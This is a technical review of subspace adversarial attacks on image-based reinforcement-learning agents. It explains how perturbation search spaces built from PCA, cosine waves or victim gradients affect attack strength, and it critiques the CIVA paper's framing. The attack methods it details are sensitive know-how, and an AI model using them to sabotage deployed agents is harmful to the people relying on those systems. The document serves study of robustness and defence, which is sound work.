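# Subspace attacks on image-based reinforcement-learning policies: search spaces from PCA, the DCT and the victim's own gradients

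## How small image changes mislead an agent, and what a subspace attack is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to choose actions that earn reward from an environment. Many agents use a neural network that takes in the current picture of a game, or of a robot's surroundings, and outputs an action. As with image classifiers, small changes to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make the network choose badly. Most attacks let the attacker change every pixel independently, but in a subspace attack the attacker builds every change by mixing a few fixed patterns in different proportions, and so has far fewer numbers to choose. The harm this can do depends heavily on which patterns the attacker starts from.

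### An agent that plays from pictures

An agent that plays the Atari game Pong might receive each frame as a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image has $D = 64 \times 64 \times 3 = 12{,}288$ numbers. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks a Pong agent with input of this size.

At time step $t$, the agent receives an image, called its observation, $o_t$. A single image does not show which way the ball is travelling, so some agents receive a short stack of recent images and others carry a memory from step to step. The policy, $\pi$, is the network that turns the observation into an action (here, a movement of the paddle), usually by giving each possible action a probability. The game then advances and produces a reward, $r_t$, which is 1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over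 an episode, and in Pong it ranges from −21 to 21.

Training usually uses a discounted version of this sum, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Many agents also contain a critic, a network that estimates the return still to come. It may estimate $V(s)$, the return to expect from situation $s$ if the agent keeps following its policy, or $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after first taking action $a$. A deep Q-network (DQN) computes $Q$ for every action and takes the action with the highest value, so it has no separate policy. The victim is the trained policy under attack, together with its critic if it has one.

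### What the attacker does

At each step the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to the observation, and the policy receives $o_t + \delta_t$ instead of $o_t$. The attacker's aim is

$$\min_{\delta_1,\ldots,\delta_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon ,$$

where the altered picture must also remain a valid image. The symbol $\|\delta_t\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget.

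Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made the first attack of this kind on trained agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, using four Atari games and three training algorithms. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more, although converting the image back to 8-bit form removes the change.

One brightness level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used that budget on Atari games. Wang and colleagues allow 24/255, because in their experiments a much smaller budget barely harmed the agent. The budgets differ so much that a score from one experiment is a poor guide to results in the other.

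The attacker changes only the image that the policy sees. The game's next state depends on its true state and the policy's action, so the attack can do harm only by changing the actions. Zhang and colleagues use this to bound the damage. For a policy without memory, the loss in expected discounted return is at most a constant times the largest change that an allowed perturbation can make to the action probabilities. In Pong, with $\gamma = 0.99$, their formula gives a constant of 19,802, although the worst and best final scores differ by only 42. The bound shows that a perturbation does no damage if it leaves the action probabilities unchanged, but it is far too loose to predict how much damage a given change will do.

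An agent's mistake affects the images it receives next, whereas a classifier's mistake does not. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises that perturbations therefore compound along an episode. One late paddle movement may do no harm, but several in a row can leave the paddle out of reach of the ball, and the agent then has to play on from that position.

Subspace attacks happen at test time, after training has fixed the victim's weights. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls attacks at this stage evasion, and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training.

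### Access, and the problem of the missing gradient

A white-box attacker can backpropagate through the victim to compute its gradients, which measure how each of the 12,288 input values affects its outputs. NIST's definition of white-box access also includes knowledge of the training data, but only the gradients matter for the attacks here. A black-box attacker sees only the victim's outputs and has two common ways to work around this. The attacker can estimate the gradients by sending the victim many slightly different images, or can compute perturbations on a reference model, a network of the attacker's own, and hope that they also work on the victim. Huang and colleagues tested the second method on agents. Perturbations computed on a policy with a different random start did less harm than white-box ones, and those computed on a policy from a different training algorithm did less still,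 though even these lowered the score substantially in most games.

Even with white-box access to the victim, an attacker cannot differentiate the reward with respect to the pixels, because the game's program computes the reward from the agent's action and provides no gradient. The attacker instead minimises a differentiable substitute, $J(o_t + \delta)$, which the victim computes and which should fall when the agent is about to do badly.

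One option is to attack the policy's action probabilities. Huang and colleagues assume that a well-trained policy's most probable action is a good one, and they lower its probability. A DQN picks the action with the largest $Q$, and the gradient of that choice is zero for almost every image, so they convert the $Q$ values into probabilities with a softmax when computing the attack, leaving the playing agent unchanged. Zhang and colleagues have a variant that pushes the whole set of action probabilities as far as possible from its original values. That distance is at its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so their method adds random noise before starting the search. Both versions share the weakness that a different action is not necessarily a worse one.

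The critic looks like a better source because it estimates what the attacker wants to reduce, but its usefulness depends on which value it estimates. The attacker wants to minimise $Q(o_t, \pi(o_t + \delta))$, the value in the true situation of the action the policy chooses when it sees the altered image. Many agents have only $V$, so an attacker might minimise $V(o_t + \delta)$ instead. Zhang and colleagues object that this is the value of the situation shown in the altered image, and does not directly measure how good the chosen action is. In Pong, a perturbation might lower the critic's estimate as if the ball were already past the paddle, while the policy still moves the paddle correctly.

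Their experiments on simulated robots suggest that the objection matters in practice. On a walking robot, minimising $V$ only lowered the average reward from 4,620 to 4,589. When they trained their own $Q$ function and attacked through it, the reward fell to 914. The gap was smaller on a hopping robot, where minimising $V$ lowered the reward from 3,168 to 1,799 and the $Q$ attack lowered it to 779. These robots receive lists of positions and velocities, so the result may not carry over to images. It is still relevant to CIVA, which also minimises the critic's value of the altered observation.

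An attacker can avoid stand-ins altogether by training an attacking agent with reinforcement learning, which does not require differentiating the game. For a fixed victim, the attacker's task is itself a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, as *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) sets out. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists two such methods, SA-RL and PA-AD. The attacker must train this agent before the attack can begin.

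### Projected gradient descent

Given a stand-in $J$, the standard way to search for a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a yardstick for classifiers. It repeats three steps:

1. Feed $o_t + \delta$ to the victim, compute $J$, and work backwards to the gradient $g = \nabla_\delta J(o_t + \delta)$, which has one entry for each of the 12,288 values.
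2. Move every value a fixed distance $\eta$ in the direction that lowers $J$: $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$.
3. Cut back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$, and any pixel that has left the valid range. This is the projection.

A single step with $\eta = \varepsilon$ is the fast gradient sign method, the one that Huang and colleagues used.

Changes of one brightness level can matter because they add up across the image. If $J$ were a linear function of the pixels, the best perturbation within the budget would be $-\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$, which would lower $J$ by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Suppose each of the $D = 12{,}288$ entries of $g$ has size 0.01 and the budget is 1/255. Then $J$ drops by $12{,}288 \times 0.01 / 255 \approx 0.48$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move $J$ by about 0.004, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{D}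 \approx 111$. Real networks are not linear, so PGD takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

Mądry and colleagues tested PGD on image classifiers, starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the runs ended at very similar values of the loss. They conjecture from this that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD with another method. Zhang and colleagues tested PGD on agents, running ten steps with a budget of 1/255 against ordinary DQNs. The average score fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible, in Pong and from 34 to 0 in the road-crossing game Freeway.

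A DQN trained to keep its preferred action stable under small perturbations still scored 21 in Pong under the same attack. So having thousands of inputs does not make the collapse inevitable. Newer defences use diffusion models, a type of image generator, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that they make budget-limited attacks less effective even when $\varepsilon$ is large. Most experiments with subspace attacks on agents should therefore be read as tests of victims without such defences, unless the experimenters state otherwise.

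### Searching among a few patterns

A subspace attack keeps the budget and the stand-in and changes what the attacker is allowed to try. The attacker fixes $r$ patterns in advance, each the size of the image, and writes them as the columns of a matrix $B$ with $D$ rows. Every perturbation then has the form

$$\delta = B\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a list of $r$ weights. The patterns are the basis, the set of all perturbations they can produce is the search space, and $r$ is its dimension, provided that no pattern is a mixture of the others. With $r = 32$, the attacker chooses 32 numbers for each image instead of 12,288. PGD works as before, except that the gradient with respect to the weights is $B^\top g$: each entry measures how strongly one pattern, as a whole, moves the stand-in.

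The basis can come from three places:

- **Image statistics.** Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a collection of images and finds the directions along which they vary most. The attacker needs typical images and nothing from the victim.
- **Cosine waves.** The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes any image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. An attacker who keeps only the slow waves gets smooth, blotchy perturbations, and needs neither data nor victim to build the basis.
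- **The victim.** The attacker collects gradients of the victim, or perturbations that already work against it, and summarises them in a few directions, usually by singular value decomposition (SVD).

Using PCA or the DCT to choose the search space assumes that the victim reacts to the patterns that are prominent in images. Building the basis from the victim's gradients avoids this assumption by measuring which patterns the victim reacts to, but it requires white-box access.

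Mądry and colleagues found that the perturbations PGD produced for a single image were nearly orthogonal to one another, and that some pointed partly against the image's gradient. They concluded that a subspace view does not capture the full variety of attacks. That seems right, but it is a weaker objection to subspace attacks than it sounds, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works, and a small search space can contain one while missing thousands of others.

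### What CIVA's two citations support

CIVA takes its basis from an agent's critic. Wang and colleagues contrast this with earlier subspace attacks, whose search spaces they describe as built from "PCA over observations or hand-crafted DCT bases". That description fits only one of the two papers they cite for it.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) uses a DCT basis to attack image classifiers, including the commercial service Google Cloud Vision. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) also attacks classifiers, but its basis consists of gradients from reference models. Its review of earlier work credits the use of PCA to Bhagoji and colleagues, but its own method does not use PCA. Neither paper involves an agent, so neither has "observations" in the reinforcement-learning sense.

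The sentence about PCA and the DCT is misleading in two ways, even though Wang and colleagues' survey of related work places both papers under supervised learning. First, it makes CIVA look more different from its predecessors than it is, since Yan and colleagues had already built a basis from gradients, though from the attacker's networks and not the victim's. Second, it suggests that CIVA improves on an established set of PCA and DCT attacks on agents, when the two cited papers contain one DCT attack on classifiers and no PCA attack. CIVA's ablation study does not provide the missing evidence from agents, because it tests the critic's basis against random directions and a basis from the agent's reward predictor, but not against a PCA or DCT basis.

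## What changes when the search is confined to a few directions

An attacker who may change every pixel can produce any perturbation that a subspace attacker can, so confining the search never improves the best available perturbation and usually makes it weaker. How much weaker depends mainly on how much of the victim's gradient lies inside the search space.

### The captured gradient share

If the $r$ patterns in $B$ are orthonormal, then $B^\top B = I$ and the perturbation $\delta = B\alpha$ has the same length as the weight vector $\alpha$, $\|\delta\|_2 = \|\alpha\|_2$. The attacker can replace any linearly independent patterns with an orthonormal set without changing the search space.

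For a small perturbation the stand-in $J$ changes almost linearly:

$$J(o_t + B\alpha) \approx J(o_t) + g^\top B\alpha = J(o_t) + (B^\top g)^\top \alpha .$$

The best weights depend on $g$ only through the projected gradient $B^\top g$. Multiplying it by $B$ gives $BB^\top g$, the part of the gradient that lies inside the search space. The rest of $g$ is at right angles to every pattern, so no choice of weights can exploit it.

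Suppose the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget $c$, which limits the length $\|\delta\|_2$ instead of the largest pixel change. In the full space the best move is straight against the gradient, and it lowers $J$ by $c\|g\|_2$. Inside the search space the best move is straight against the projected gradient, and it lowers $J$ by $c\|B^\top g\|_2$. The second drop is smaller by the factor $\sqrt{\rho}$, where

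$$\rho = \frac{\|B^\top g\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

is the captured gradient share. A basis that captures a quarter of the squared gradient keeps half of the first-order effect. The share varies from frame to frame, because $g$ does.

A random basis gives a baseline. The shares across a complete set of $D$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, so one random direction captures $1/D$ on average and $r$ of them capture $r/D$. With $r = 32$ and $D = 12{,}288$, $\rho$ averages 0.26% and its square root is about 0.05, so the attacker keeps roughly 5% of the effect and would need almost 20 times the budget to recover the rest.

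Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested this scaling on image classifiers. They ran PGD in a different random subspace for each image and varied the subspace's dimension and the budget. When they multiplied the $\ell_2$ budget by $\sqrt{r/D}$, the success curves for different dimensions nearly coincided, as the linear calculation predicts. This held for a small network on handwritten digits, a mid-sized one on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and a large one on ImageNet. Most of their subspaces were random sets of pixels, but subspaces built from patterns spread over the whole image gave similar results on the digits.

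With a per-pixel budget, Godfrey and colleagues had to multiply the budget by $r/D$ for random sets of pixels, rather than by its square root. Under a linear approximation, the largest drop this budget allows is a sum with one term per pixel value, so an attacker who controls a tenth of the values can achieve about a tenth of that drop.

For patterns that cover the whole image, $\rho$ still limits how much the attack can lower $J$. If no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation has length at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{D}$ and lowers $J$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\rho D}\,\|g\|_2$. In the earlier example, where each pixel can change by at most one brightness level, restricting the attack to a typical random basis of 32 patterns cuts the drop in $J$ from 0.48 to at most 0.025.

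An attack can sometimes lose most of its effect and still succeed, because many unrestricted attacks are much stronger than they need to be to change a classifier's answer. Godfrey and colleagues found that success dropped sharply only when the subspace had fewer than about 10% of the input dimensions. But a random basis of 32 patterns is far below that threshold.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

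A black-box attacker has to estimate $g$, and here a small search space can save work. The attacker moves the image a tiny distance $\sigma$ along a direction $u$ of length 1 and observes the change in $J$:

$$\frac{J(o_t + \sigma u) - J(o_t)}{\sigma} \approx u^\top g .$$

Each such probe measures the gradient along one direction. Measuring the full gradient takes 12,288 probes and one query on the unaltered image, and an attacker targeting an agent needs the same number again for the next frame.

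With only $q$ random probes at right angles to one another, the attacker recovers on average $q/D$ of the squared gradient. If the attacker draws the probes from inside the search space, they recover on average $q/r$ of the part that lies there, or $\rho q/r$ of the whole, as long as $q \le r$. Confinement therefore pays only if

$$\frac{\rho q}{r} > \frac{q}{D}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \rho > \frac{r}{D}.$$

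A random basis captures a fraction $r/D$ of the gradient's squared norm on average. With fewer random directions, each probe recovers a larger share of the gradient inside the subspace, but the subspace contains proportionally less of the gradient. A basis therefore saves queries only if it captures a larger fraction than $r/D$.

The table works this out for $r = 32$ and $D = 12{,}288$.

| Captured gradient share $\rho$ | First-order effect kept, $\sqrt{\rho}$ | Gradient recovered per probe, relative to the full space |
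|---|---|---|
| 0.26% (random basis) | 5% | 1× |
| 1% | 10% | 3.8× |
| 10% | 32% | 38× |
| 50% | 71% | 192× |

The restricted attacker's advantage is temporary, because after 32 probes the attacker knows the whole projected gradient and further probes inside the search space give no new information. An unrestricted attacker keeps learning and catches up after $\rho D$ probes, about 1,229 when $\rho$ is 10%.

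Many attacks draw their probes independently, so the probes partly overlap. A theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives the error of the resulting gradient estimate for any distribution of probes. For uniformly random probes, it implies a recovered share of $q/(D+q-1)$ in the full space and $\rho q/(r+q-1)$ inside the search space. Both are close to the earlier formulas when $q$ is small. But with $q = r = 32$, overlap cuts the share recovered inside the search space to about half of $\rho$, and the basis must capture 0.51% of the gradient to break even, twice the earlier figure.

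Cheng and colleagues study the extreme case of a single pattern, the gradient of a reference model. By their formula, random probes become unnecessary once the pattern's captured share reaches $(2q-1)/(D+2q-2)$. For $q = 50$ probes and $D = 12{,}288$ dimensions, this threshold is only 0.8%, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees between the pattern and the true gradient. Once the share reaches the threshold, the best of the estimators they consider uses the pattern alone, because in so many dimensions even a pattern almost perpendicular to the gradient can be a good guide.

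The attacker can also estimate $\rho$ before relying on a basis. Probing each pattern once gives $\|B^\top g\|_2$. Cheng and colleagues estimate the length of the full gradient from $S$ separate random probes, by averaging the squared measurements and multiplying by $D$. The ratio of the two squared lengths estimates $\rho$, and the whole procedure takes $r + S + 1$ queries.

### Random subspaces on CIFAR-10

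Yan and colleagues ran a black-box test of random subspaces before they turned to reference models. They attacked a wide residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with $D = 3{,}072$ values, and allowed at most 2,000 queries per image. For each image they generated $r$ random perpendicular patterns and kept them throughout the attack. At every step they used two queries to test a random mixture of the patterns, updated a running estimate of the gradient and adjusted the image.

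Once $r$ passed 500, the failure rate and the mean and median query counts barely changed. At $r = 2{,}000$, about 10% of the attacks failed, which is similar to the rate in the full space.

Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem has fewer dimensions than the pixel count suggests. The break-even condition offers a simpler explanation. Random patterns carry no information about the victim, so a probe inside a random subspace recovers as much of the gradient, on average, as a probe outside it. At $r = 500$ the average captured share is 16%, which preserves about 40% of the first-order effect, and that was apparently enough for most of these images. The test shows that the attack was stronger than it needed to be. It does not show that the victim's gradients are concentrated in a few hundred directions, because a random subspace would not line up with those directions even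 if they existed.

The calculation also covers only one gradient at one image, whereas Yan and colleagues carry their estimate from step to step while the image changes. Measurements go out of date as this happens, and the attacker can renew all of them more often in a smaller space. A small random subspace could therefore help even though it gains nothing on any single gradient. The calculation also leaves out how close an image is to the point where the classifier's output changes, which determines how much effect the attacker needs.

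The update step is another complication. In their main attack, Yan and colleagues estimate the gradient from the basis but then use only the sign of the estimate at each pixel, changing every pixel by the same amount. The resulting pattern of signs is rarely a mixture of the basis patterns. If the random-subspace test used the same step, the basis limited what the attacker could learn about the gradient but did not confine the perturbation.

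### Why a white-box attacker needs another reason

An attacker who has the victim's weights saves no queries by confining the search to a subspace. One backward pass through the network gives all 12,288 entries of $g$. To get the 32 entries of $B^\top g$, the attacker runs the same full pass and then multiplies $g$ by $B^\top$, which adds about 393,000 multiplications, very few compared with the pass itself.

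CIVA follows this route, computing the pixel gradient and then projecting it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that their subspace search is about ten times faster per frame than full-pixel PGD, which they attribute to the reduction from 12,288 variables to 32. That reduction cannot account for most of the speed-up if both methods make the same number of backward passes.

A confined white-box attack can still do better in practice than an unconfined one, for reasons outside the first-order calculation:

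- **Shared patterns.** The attacker can begin each frame's search from the weights of the previous frame. A victim with memory then receives a steady push in one direction, where separate searches might produce perturbations that cancel out over time.
- **Smoothness.** Broad, smooth patterns may survive processing that averages neighbouring pixels, while pixel-level noise may not.
- **Regularisation.** PGD in the full space can find quirks of a single image that lower the stand-in without changing the agent's action. A basis computed from many frames excludes most of these quirks.

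CIVA's results on a simulated walking robot are consistent with all three. The attack restricted to the critic's basis lowered the reward by 26.07%, while full-pixel PGD lowered it by only 12.61%, even though its search space included the same perturbations. The full-pixel version also lacked CIVA's smoothing over time, but removing the smoothing from CIVA barely changed its reward drop, so that difference explains little of the gap.

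A random basis of 32 patterns lowered the reward by 6.90%, more than half as much as full-pixel PGD. The first-order calculation would give it about 5% of the effect on $J$. Each reward figure averages only five episodes, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that $\rho$, which describes the stand-in at a single frame, predicts lost reward poorly.

### Keeping to the basis and to the pixel budget

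The clipping step of ordinary PGD can push a perturbation out of the search space. Suppose an image has two pixels and the search space contains only multiples of the pattern $(2, 1)$, so the first pixel must always change by twice as much as the second. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and a gradient step proposes $\delta = (2, 1)$, clipping each pixel's change to $[-1, 1]$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the search space.

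- Clipping gives $(1, 1)$. This meets the budget but is no longer a multiple of $(2, 1)$.
- Projecting $(1, 1)$ back onto the line gives $(1.2, 0.6)$. This is a multiple of the pattern, but the first pixel exceeds the budget.
- Rescaling the original proposal gives $(1, 0.5)$, which satisfies both conditions.

Repeated clipping and projecting approaches the same answer. The next two rounds give $(1.04, 0.52)$ and $(1.008, 0.504)$. CIVA performs one such round after each gradient step and clips the final perturbation, so the perturbation always meets the budget but may lie slightly outside the search space.

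Rescaling is exact, but with thousands of pixels it can leave much of the budget unused, because the pixel with the largest change sets the scale for all the others. In a mixture of random patterns over 12,288 values, the largest change is typically about four times the root-mean-square change, so after rescaling a typical pixel uses only about a quarter of its budget. For a single cosine wave running across the image, the ratio is about 1.4. Two bases that capture the same share of the gradient can therefore produce attacks of different strength under a per-pixel budget, and the basis whose patterns have the lower ratio has the advantage.

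If $J$ were linear, the attacker could find the best weights exactly by solving a linear programme with 32 unknowns and an upper and a lower limit for each of the 12,288 values. For a real network, the attacker would have to solve a new programme at every gradient step.

The valid pixel range adds a difficulty that rescaling cannot fix. If a pixel is black and the perturbation would darken it further, the picture stays valid only if the whole perturbation is scaled to zero. Godfrey and colleagues clip the picture to the valid range and then project the change back onto the subspace, but the projection can push pixels out of range again. In practice, an attacker either tolerates a small departure from the search space or changes the weights so that no pixel leaves the range.

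### When a small search space contains a working perturbation

The first-order calculation gives the size of the effect but does not show whether it is large enough to change a decision. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, prove conditions under which it is. They study a two-class classifier that decides by the sign of a function $f(x)$, and an attacker with $\ell_2$ budget $c$ who tries to turn positive decisions into negative ones. The fooling rate is the fraction of positively classified images for which the search space contains a successful perturbation within the budget.

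Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The gradient of $f$ changes smoothly: between two images a distance $d$ apart, it changes by at most $Ld$.
2. The gradient has length at least $\beta$, except on a fraction $\gamma$ of the images.
3. The search space is well aligned with the gradient: $\sqrt{\rho} \ge a$, except on a fraction $p$ of the images.

Let $m(x) = f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ be the margin, roughly the distance the attacker must move the image to change the decision. For budgets up to $a\beta/L$, the theorem gives

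$$\text{fooling rate} \;\ge\; \Pr\!\left[m(x) \le \tfrac{1}{2}ac\right] - p - \gamma .$$

When the basis is random, the bound applies to the average over bases.

The proof follows the projected gradient in a straight line. After a distance $s$, the value of $f$ has fallen by at least $\sqrt{\rho}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2\, s - Ls^2/2$. The first term is the decrease if $f$ were linear, and the second is the most that curvature can reduce it. If the margin is small enough, $f$ reaches zero within a distance of $2m(x)/\sqrt{\rho}$, before curvature can cancel the decrease.

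With $a = 0.05$, about the typical value of $\sqrt{\rho}$ for a random basis of 32 patterns, the theorem counts images whose margin is at most 2.5% of the budget. If the basis captures half of the squared gradient, $a$ is 0.71 and the limit rises to 35%. Poor alignment also lowers the largest budget that the theorem covers. The largest margin covered at any budget is $a^2\beta/(2L)$, which is about 200 times smaller for the random basis than for the basis that captures half of the squared gradient.

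For convex $f$, Dohmatob and colleagues also prove that if $\sqrt{\rho}$ never exceeds $\tilde a$, the fooling rate is at most the fraction of images with margin up to $\tilde a c$. When $a$ and $\tilde a$ are close, this upper bound and the lower bound differ by a factor of two in the margin, so $\sqrt{\rho}$ controls what the attacker can achieve. Neural networks are generally not convex, so only the lower bound applies to them.

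The theory also explains the appeal of a basis built from the victim's gradients. Dohmatob and colleagues scale each image's gradient to length 1 and find the directions that best summarise these scaled gradients. The first $r$ directions capture an average gradient share equal to the sum of their eigenvalues, and no other basis of the same size captures a larger average share on those images. Their proof uses the raw gradient directions, but in their experiment they subtract the average direction first, as PCA normally does. An attacker who subtracts the average may discard a direction that lowers $f$ on almost every image.

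An attack can sometimes succeed without good alignment. Dohmatob and colleagues consider a classifier whose positive region is a ball, with images spread evenly inside it. In many dimensions, almost all of the ball's volume lies near its surface, so nearly every image is close to the boundary. With $D = 12{,}288$, their bound implies that moving every image by 5% of the radius in the same arbitrary direction pushes at least 97% of them out of the ball. This result is idealised, because real images do not fill a region evenly.

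Dohmatob and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated data and on a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from eights, and the measured fooling rates stayed above the predicted minimum. None of the experiments involved agents. The main theorem requires a gradient that changes smoothly, but networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have gradients that jump. For these networks, Dohmatob and colleagues use a separate assumption that the gradient hardly changes near each image.

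One could apply the main theorem to an agent by letting $f$ be the difference between the policy's scores for two actions. The fooling rate would then be the fraction of frames on which the attacker can switch which of the two scores higher. Even if the policy met the theorem's assumptions, the theorem would not determine how much reward the agent loses from those switches.

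## Search spaces built from the principal components of images

PCA chooses the basis from images alone, so the basis is not guaranteed to capture more of the victim's gradient than a random basis of the same size.

### Building the basis

The attacker starts with $n$ typical images, each written as a list of $D$ pixel values, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$.

1. Average the images and subtract this mean image from each of them.
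2. Place the centred images side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, and form the covariance matrix $C = XX^\top / n$. Each entry measures how two pixel values vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $C$. These are patterns $u_i$ of length 1, at right angles to one another, with $Cu_i = \lambda_i u_i$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the images along $u_i$.
4. Sort the patterns from largest to smallest variance and keep the first $r$ as the columns of $B$.

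The first step keeps the leading pattern from mostly reproducing the average image. The $r$ patterns then reproduce the centred images with the smallest possible squared error and keep a fraction $\sum_{i \le r} \lambda_i / \sum_i \lambda_i$ of the variance. The captured gradient share is a different quantity, $\rho = \sum_{i \le r} (u_i^\top g)^2 / \|g\|_2^2$, whose formula does not contain the eigenvalues.

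For images with 12,288 values, $C$ has about 151 million entries. An attacker with fewer images than pixel values can avoid computing $C$ by taking the SVD of the data matrix, $X = USV^\top$. The columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of $C$, and the singular values $s_i$ give the variances, $\lambda_i = s_i^2/n$. The attacker can also get the same patterns from $X^\top X$, which has only one million entries for 1,000 images. Each unit eigenvector $v_i$ of $X^\top X$ with eigenvalue $s_i^2 > 0$ gives the pattern $u_i = Xv_i/s_i$. Centred images sum to zero, so $n$ of them give at most $n-1$ patterns with nonzero variance.

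Randomised approximations of PCA can handle still larger problems. *QEBA* (2020) uses one, but applies it to gradients from reference models instead of to images. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) scales PCA to large photographs by treating the rows of a single image as the data. The resulting components are each the size of one row, so they do not provide a basis for whole-image perturbations.

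### Frames from an agent's own play

PCA ignores the order of its images, so it doesn't account for consecutive game frames being nearly identical. Suppose the strength of a pattern in one frame has a correlation of 0.95 with its strength in the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further frame. Then 10,000 consecutive frames estimate that pattern's variance only about as precisely as 500 independent ones. Frames taken far apart, from many episodes, give a more reliable basis for the same amount of computation.

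If the policy receives a stack of frames, each principal component covers the whole stack and can include motion. For example, a pattern $u$ might have variance $\lambda$ in each of two frames, with correlation $c$ between its strengths in the two frames and no correlation with other patterns. PCA then finds two patterns for the stack. One repeats $u$ in both frames and has variance $\lambda(1+c)$. The other has $u$ in one frame and $-u$ in the other, and has variance $\lambda(1-c)$. With $c = 0.95$, the repeated pattern has 39 times the variance of the changing one, so a short list of leading components will contain mostly repeated patterns. An attacker who uses them can alter what appears in the stack but has little control over how it appears to move, which matters if the policy has to judge the direction of a ball.

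An attacker who can alter the policy's input only through the camera has even less freedom. Each altered frame stays in the stack for several steps, so at each step the attacker can perturb only the newest frame.

The basis also depends on which states the policy visits. A strong Pong player and a random one put the paddle in different places and play different rallies, so their frames have different principal components. A successful attack can push the agent into situations that were rare in clean play, where the original basis may fit poorly. The attacker could collect frames during the attack and recompute the basis.

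### Estimating a gradient along principal components

*Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017) uses principal components to attack image classifiers. It does not attack agents, so its results do not test any of the points about frames.

Their attacker sees the classifier's output probabilities and also has images that resemble its training data. The logarithms of the probabilities give the network's logits, its scores before the softmax, up to a constant. The gap between the logit of the correct class and that of the runner-up then serves as the stand-in $J$, because the classifier makes a mistake once the gap falls below zero. For each of the first $r$ components, the attacker moves the image a small distance $\sigma$ both ways and computes

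$$a_i = \frac{J(x + \sigma u_i) - J(x - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma} .$$

The sum $\hat g = \sum_{i \le r} a_i u_i$ approximates $BB^\top g$, the part of the gradient inside the search space. The attacker then changes every pixel by the full budget, $\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$, or takes several smaller steps and estimates the gradient again at each one.

The basis limits the gradient estimate but not the perturbation, because the attack takes the sign of the estimate, as does the main attack of Yan and colleagues.

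Each estimate takes $2r$ queries instead of $2D$. Bhagoji and colleagues used 100 components for the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 784 pixel values, and 400 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. They compared these with a method that divides the pixel values into random groups of eight and shifts the values in each group together. The groups form a random basis of nearly the same size, 98 patterns on MNIST and 384 on CIFAR-10, so they make a good baseline. Such a basis captures about an eighth of the squared gradient on average, unless most entries of the gradient share a sign.

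The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier got wrong after the attack. The last row comes from the later version of the work, *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues), and counts only images that the classifier assigned to a wrong class chosen in advance. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 1, and by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

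| Attack | All pixel values | Principal components | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 step | 92.9 | 88.1 | 61.5 |
| MNIST, 40 steps | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 step | 86.0 | 66.9 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps, chosen class | 100.0 | 81.0 | 97.0 |

On MNIST, using principal components instead of all pixel values reduced the queries needed for a single step from 1,568 to 200 and lowered the success rate by less than five points. Random groups did much worse with nearly the same number of queries. This suggests that the leading components capture more of this network's gradient than a random basis does, although Bhagoji and colleagues measured success, not the share of the gradient captured.

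The advantage disappears on CIFAR-10, where a single step with 400 components did no better than one with random groups, and ten steps with a chosen class did considerably worse. Using the components also led to larger changes, with a mean $\ell_2$ length of 223, compared with 126 for the random groups.

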